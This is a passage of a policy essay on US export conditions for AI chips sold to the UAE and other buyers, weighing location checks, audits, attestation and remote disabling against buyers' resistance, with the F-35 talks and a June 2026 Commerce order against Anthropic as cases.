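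The more technical criticism is that the rule gives up control over how the UAE uses the chips. Earlier licenses limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, and Just Security points out that those limits disappear when nobody needs a license. BIS's November rule on remote access has probably restored some of them. Under the July rule, a place on the list does not override restrictions on particular uses and users, so the November rule should still apply to G42. But the US government can no longer review each sale and attach conditions to it.

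Core42 rejects the criticism. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", and the company argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). That could be true if easier access persuades G42 to keep investing in its safeguards and avoid Chinese suppliers. But the rule does not require G42 to finish its Common Operating Picture, which Washington had praised only months before. BIS could have made finishing it a condition of approval, and G42 would have had little reason to object because it had volunteered the system.

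American ownership, which G42 has promised, is the main thing the United States might still gain. If G42 keeps its promise, critics will have less to complain about. Otherwise, BIS will have to decide in 2027 whether to remove G42, the country's leading AI company, from the list, which would do some damage to relations with a government BIS has just called a close partner.

### The F-35 talks

The UAE has refused American terms before. In January 2021 it completed agreements for a $23 billion arms package that included up to 50 F-35 fighter jets for $10.4 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). That December it suspended talks on delivering the jets. The National's *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns* (2021) quoted an anonymous Emirati official who blamed "technical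 requirements, sovereign operational restrictions and cost-benefit analysis". TRT World reported that the restrictions concerned how and where the UAE could use the aircraft. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the Pentagon's conditions on buyers were "universal, non-negotiable and not specific to the UAE".

Sovereignty may not have been the only reason, or even the main one. The embassy cited technological advances, regional changes and new priorities in a statement quoted in Gulf Business' *UAE says it’s suspending F-35 talks with the US* (2021). The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) concluded that the UAE was resisting American demands to limit its ties with China, but a person familiar with the deal told The National that the dispute was about sovereignty, not China. The talks had still not produced a sale by May 2024, when Gosselin-Malo's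 *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (2024) was published.

The F-35 case is relevant to AI chips because the UAE apparently objected to American limits on equipment it would already own. A geofence or a kill switch would be a similar limit, and an Emirati official might well object in the same words. A location check that leaves the chip running is much less like the F-35 terms because it doesn't limit how or where the owner may use the chip, even if a failed check can lead to penalties later.

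The comparison is weaker on the buyer's alternatives. The UAE bought French Rafale fighters in 2021, which the Soufan Center interpreted as pressure on Washington to relax its terms. But no supplier outside the United States can match Nvidia's chips in both quality and quantity. Emirati officials told CSIS that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to separate from China in AI.

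G42's behavior also suggests that the UAE is more flexible about chips than it was about jets. G42 cut ties with Chinese suppliers, and the Soufan Center thought a similar demand had blocked the F-35 sale. The company also accepted Microsoft's limits on surveillance and on sharing technology with foreign militaries. But these commitments applied to a company that wanted to grow, while the F-35 terms would have restricted the country's armed forces in wartime. The armed forces can now import AI chips without a license or any hardware control, so Washington does not yet know whether they would accept such a control.

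## Which export conditions can survive resistance

A buyer will put up with an unwelcome export condition if American chips are still worth more to it than the next best option. It accepts if

V − c − pL ≥ A

Here V is the value of the US chips, c is the cost of complying with the condition, p is the buyer's estimate of the chance of a cut-off, and L is the loss if one happens. A is the value of the best alternative, which might be Chinese chips, rented computing or a smaller project.

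Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chips are worth V = 100, compliance costs c = 5, the loss is L = 200 and the alternative is worth A = 60. The loss exceeds the value of the chips because a bank that has built its services around the machines would lose more than the machines. After compliance costs, the chips are worth 95, which is 35 more than the alternative. The buyer therefore accepts if the expected loss, 200p, is at most 35, so p can be at most 17.5 percent.

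| Change to the example | Highest p at which the buyer accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| The alternative improves from 60 to 80 | 7.5% |
| The alternative is worth only 20 | 37.5% |
| Compliance costs 15 instead of 5 | 12.5% |
| The loss from a cut-off falls from 200 to 100 | 35% |

When the US visibly cuts off one customer, p rises for other buyers. Suppose a buyer puts p at 10 percent, so the chips are worth 75 after all costs. If Washington then cuts off another customer and the buyer raises its estimate to 20 percent, the chips are worth only 55. The buyer chooses the alternative, although neither the chips nor the condition has changed. Washington could win the buyer back by making the chips worth 5 more, for example with faster licensing, or by reducing the loss from 200 to 175, for which a guaranteed notice period might be enough.

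The loss also depends on the control. If a cut-off stops only future deliveries, L might be 80, and a buyer that puts p at 20 percent would still value the chips at 79 and accept. If the control were a remote shutdown that stops machines already in use, L would be 200 again and the same buyer would refuse. A government can therefore distrust Washington a good deal and still agree to a location check.

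No buyer can measure p this precisely, and a defense ministry may refuse any arrangement with even a small chance of wartime disaster. The formula is more useful for showing which way a change pushes the decision than for predicting the decision itself.

### How good the alternatives are

For a large buyer, the alternatives to US chips are still poor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, which gives Huawei less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at about 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions meant to favor Huawei.

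The UAE's preliminary deal in May 2025 was for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. If these were average 2026 Nvidia chips, they would be equivalent to nearly 2 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei will make this year for all its customers.

SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it calculates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is only the part of the chip that calculates, and Epoch thinks the real shortage is in the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, and SMIC's spare capacity would not raise it much.

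A small buyer may have a better alternative. On paper, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300. Epoch assumes it will cost half as much, or about $20,000, so the B300 would deliver about 3.4 times as much arithmetic speed per dollar. But the two chips would offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answers. A ministry that wanted a few hundred chips to run an existing model might find Huawei's adequate, though their software is less mature. It would struggle to train a leading model on them.

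Huawei would also need spare chips to export. In July 2025 it was offering small volumes of an older model to customers in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Thailand and Malaysia, but had closed no deals, according to GuruFocus' *Huawei's AI Chip Play*. The offers still seem to have helped buyers. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Trump officials who favored the Gulf chip deals saw Huawei's efforts as a further reason to go ahead. Buyers can benefit from a rival supplier without ordering from it if Washington worries that they might.

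Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Washington can therefore probably count on buyers having only a weak alternative to Nvidia for several years, at least in deals as large as the UAE's.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the United States can deliver the control it asks for, which depends on the vendor being able and willing to build it. Nvidia could offer location checks quickly because its chips already sign messages with their own keys, but a competitor whose chips lack that feature might need a new design. If BIS refused export licenses until Nvidia wrote and signed firmware for an expiring license, Nvidia would have to decide whether its foreign sales were worth the risk of putting a kill switch in its products.

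The formula also leaves out that a host state can withdraw its acceptance after the machines arrive. The state has physical possession of them, so it can keep inspectors out, cut the network cable or take over the building. Only an expiring license would still stop the chips, which helps explain why it is so hard to get accepted. With any other control, the American remedy is to withhold the next delivery. The buyer therefore decides again each year whether to keep complying, and because it already owns the earlier chips, it has to consider only whether future ones are worth the trouble.

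A host state can also set conditions that conflict with US conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the US required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company could not fully obey both governments, however much it valued the chips.

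### Conditions ranked by how much they ask

The table starts with the least demanding condition.

| Condition | Who has resisted it | Who has accepted it | What it would give the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Nobody prominent, though a G42 executive complained about compliance costs in general | Exporters and the buyers who supply their paperwork | A paper trail, which smugglers can falsify |
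| On-site audits | Some end users who restricted access to their sites | G42, Nvidia's customers, and sponsors of the Chip Security Act as an alternative to software | A count of the machines on the day of the visit |
| Location checks | The Semiconductor Industry Association and China's internet regulator | Nvidia, which now requires them of foreign neoclouds, and G42, which offered its own | Early warning that chips have moved or stopped responding |
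| Attestation of firmware | No buyer on the public record | Customers who use confidential computing or Fleet Intelligence | Evidence that chips are genuine and run approved firmware |
| Reporting of workloads | Governments worried about foreign access to their data | G42, in a voluntary plan | Evidence of who uses the chips and what for, including remote customers |
| Remote disabling | Nvidia and China's internet regulator | No vendor, buyer or host state in public | Power to stop chips already sold, if the command arrives or a license runs out |

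Record-keeping takes buyers and exporters almost no time. The Federal Register notice on the UAE estimates the burden of BIS's five-year retention rule at less than a minute. Audits are more burdensome, but the main obstacle is that BIS has too few people to carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, but no such system exists yet. They also warn that an operator could use AI to fake the video in a remote inspection, which may make this cheaper kind of audit less reliable.

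Buyers who refuse a location check may already risk losing official partner status as well as their next order. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies reportedly have to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Losing that status would hurt a company that advertises it, but would not affect the chips it has already installed.

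Firmware attestation is only a slightly larger demand than a location check, and Fleet Intelligence already combines the two. A BIS requirement that every workload run under attestation would be a much larger demand, because revoking a certificate could then make a chip unusable.

Workload reporting covers several demands, the mildest of which concerns who the customers are. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has given its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. To show compliance, partners would have to know who their customers are and tell Nvidia something about them, but they would not have to know or report what those customers compute. G42's plan to track individual tokens goes much further, and a cloud company that did this could lose customers who value their privacy.

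Buyers may also accept a strict condition because nobody can check compliance. Under the January rule on H200s, exporters must certify that model weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without permission from BIS, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under that rule. But weights are easily copied files, and BIS has no obvious way to learn that someone in China has copied them. The certification gives prosecutors something to use if a violation is discovered, but buyers' acceptance of it is poor evidence that Chinese companies would accept an effective control.

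The first five conditions mostly raise the buyer's compliance cost. They may also raise p a little, because an honest buyer could lose its next delivery over a false alarm. With remote disabling, the buyer could also lose machines already in use, and a simple shutdown command would do little against smugglers. Remote disabling is therefore the worst of the six conditions for a legitimate buyer, and probably not a very good one for Washington.

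### Controls that need no new chip feature

Washington can get much of what it wants from hardware controls by choosing who runs the chips, as it does with the list of operators that can import chips into the UAE without a license. The commerce secretary decides on applications after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Approval is valuable and Washington can withdraw it, so an operator has a reason to behave well even if nobody is watching its chips. But BIS still needs a way to learn about bad behavior, which the list does not provide. The UAE rule does not require operators to accept audits or location checks to keep their approval, and approval would work better if it did.

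Under the UAE's preliminary deal of 2025, G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year, and American companies running data centers in the country would have received 400,000. The US government could then have given orders directly to those American companies.

American ownership would give Washington the same power over a local company. If G42 became American, Washington could forbid it to serve a particular customer, and G42's own administrators would cut that customer off with an ordinary login. This is the closest substitute for a kill switch, and it adds no new security flaw to the chips. But the data center would still be in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE government ordered the staff to keep the machines running, they would have to choose which government to obey, and the UAE could send police to enforce its order, while Washington could not.

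Limits on quantity are easier to enforce than most conditions, because Nvidia and BIS can count chips before export. Nvidia has accepted such limits in principle. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported the company's view that Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to countries of concern "and in what quantities". A limit caps how much computing a dishonest buyer can divert, although it cannot prevent diversion.

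Delivering the chips in stages would give BIS more leverage. Suppose a buyer orders 100,000 chips and receives 25,000 every six months. If an audit finds 5,000 missing after the first delivery, BIS can hold back the other 75,000. Rapid progress in chips strengthens this threat. Nvidia says its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the previous generation. A data center that could not buy Rubin would keep working, but its owner would soon pay far more than competitors for the electricity to do the same amount of computing.

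### The Anthropic order of June 2026

The fourth substitute is a legal order to an American company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to the AI company Anthropic, which had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

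Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the Anthropic models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. Fable 5 became publicly available again on June 30, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

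Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a new license requirement on one company. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that this letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

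The order needed no special hardware because Anthropic could switch off its own service. A similar order would have much less effect on a data center in Abu Dhabi that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

The order also had a weaker legal basis than its quick result might suggest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules on foreign nationals inside the United States cover the "release" of technology, while someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, partly on these grounds. Anthropic complied long before any court could settle the question, and most companies that depend on the government's goodwill would probably do the same. An order to stop shipping chips would have a much stronger legal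 basis, because a chip that crosses a border is plainly an export.

For foreign customers, the withdrawal was the kind of visible cut-off that raises p. The State of AI, citing The Korea Times, reported that allied governments and companies renewed their calls for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on systems that a foreign government can switch off. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) described the uncertainty about when Washington would act, and what would satisfy it, as a "standing risk premium" on advanced AI. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal", which did little to reduce that premium.

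The administration has since finalized a framework for reviewing new models before release, but has not published it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with other foreign governments. A buyer in Riyadh cannot sensibly estimate p under secret rules and may well assume the worst. Publishing the rules would leave Washington nearly all its power and could make foreign buyers less afraid of that power.

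The June order may even have made American chips more attractive. A government that worries about losing access to a model hosted in Virginia has more reason to own chips and run an open-weight model at home, but it would also be less willing to accept chips that someone in the United States could switch off.

### Is resistance only a bargaining position?

The case for taking resistance seriously may be overstated. In the illustrative example, a buyer that estimates p at 5 percent is 25 better off with American chips than with the alternative. It could accept five more conditions that each made it 5 worse off before it had any reason to switch. Until then, it can complain in the hope of better terms, but a seller with few rivals can ignore the complaints.

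Events since 2025 fit this view quite well. G42 removed Chinese equipment and offered Washington continuous information about its chips. Nvidia had defended location software as the customer's choice, but made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds in November 2026, when Congress and federal investigators were pressing the company hard. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that members of both parties were "of one mind" on national security, according to Hendrix's transcript. Huang wrote in his statement that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". Since Nvidia said this under oath, it would probably comply with much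 stricter conditions if Congress wrote them into law.

Some conditions are missing because Washington did not ask for them. In 2025 Lawfare argued that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale and should use that to win concessions from the Gulf. It suggested limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies and replacing Chinese cloud services, such as the Tencent system behind the UAE's TAMM government platform. BIS's July 2026 rule contains neither condition. Emirati resistance cannot explain why the rule lacks hardware controls either, since there is no public sign that BIS proposed any.

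The argument is weaker for host states than for Nvidia, which cannot move out of reach of American law. China's government limited imports of Nvidia's chips even though demand was strong enough to push the black-market price of a rack of B300s to $2.8 million, as Downing reported in November 2026. Beijing seems to have valued independence from American suppliers enough to accept a shortage of chips, and more pressure from Washington would probably strengthen that preference.

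The argument on remote disabling is also untested. Nvidia eventually accepted a check that leaves the chip running, and G42 offered to let American officials watch but did not offer to let them switch anything off. A buyer with no good alternative might accept a kill switch too. It would then have a strong reason to pay for an alternative, keep its most important services off American chips, and look for a way to disable the switch once the machines were in its own building.
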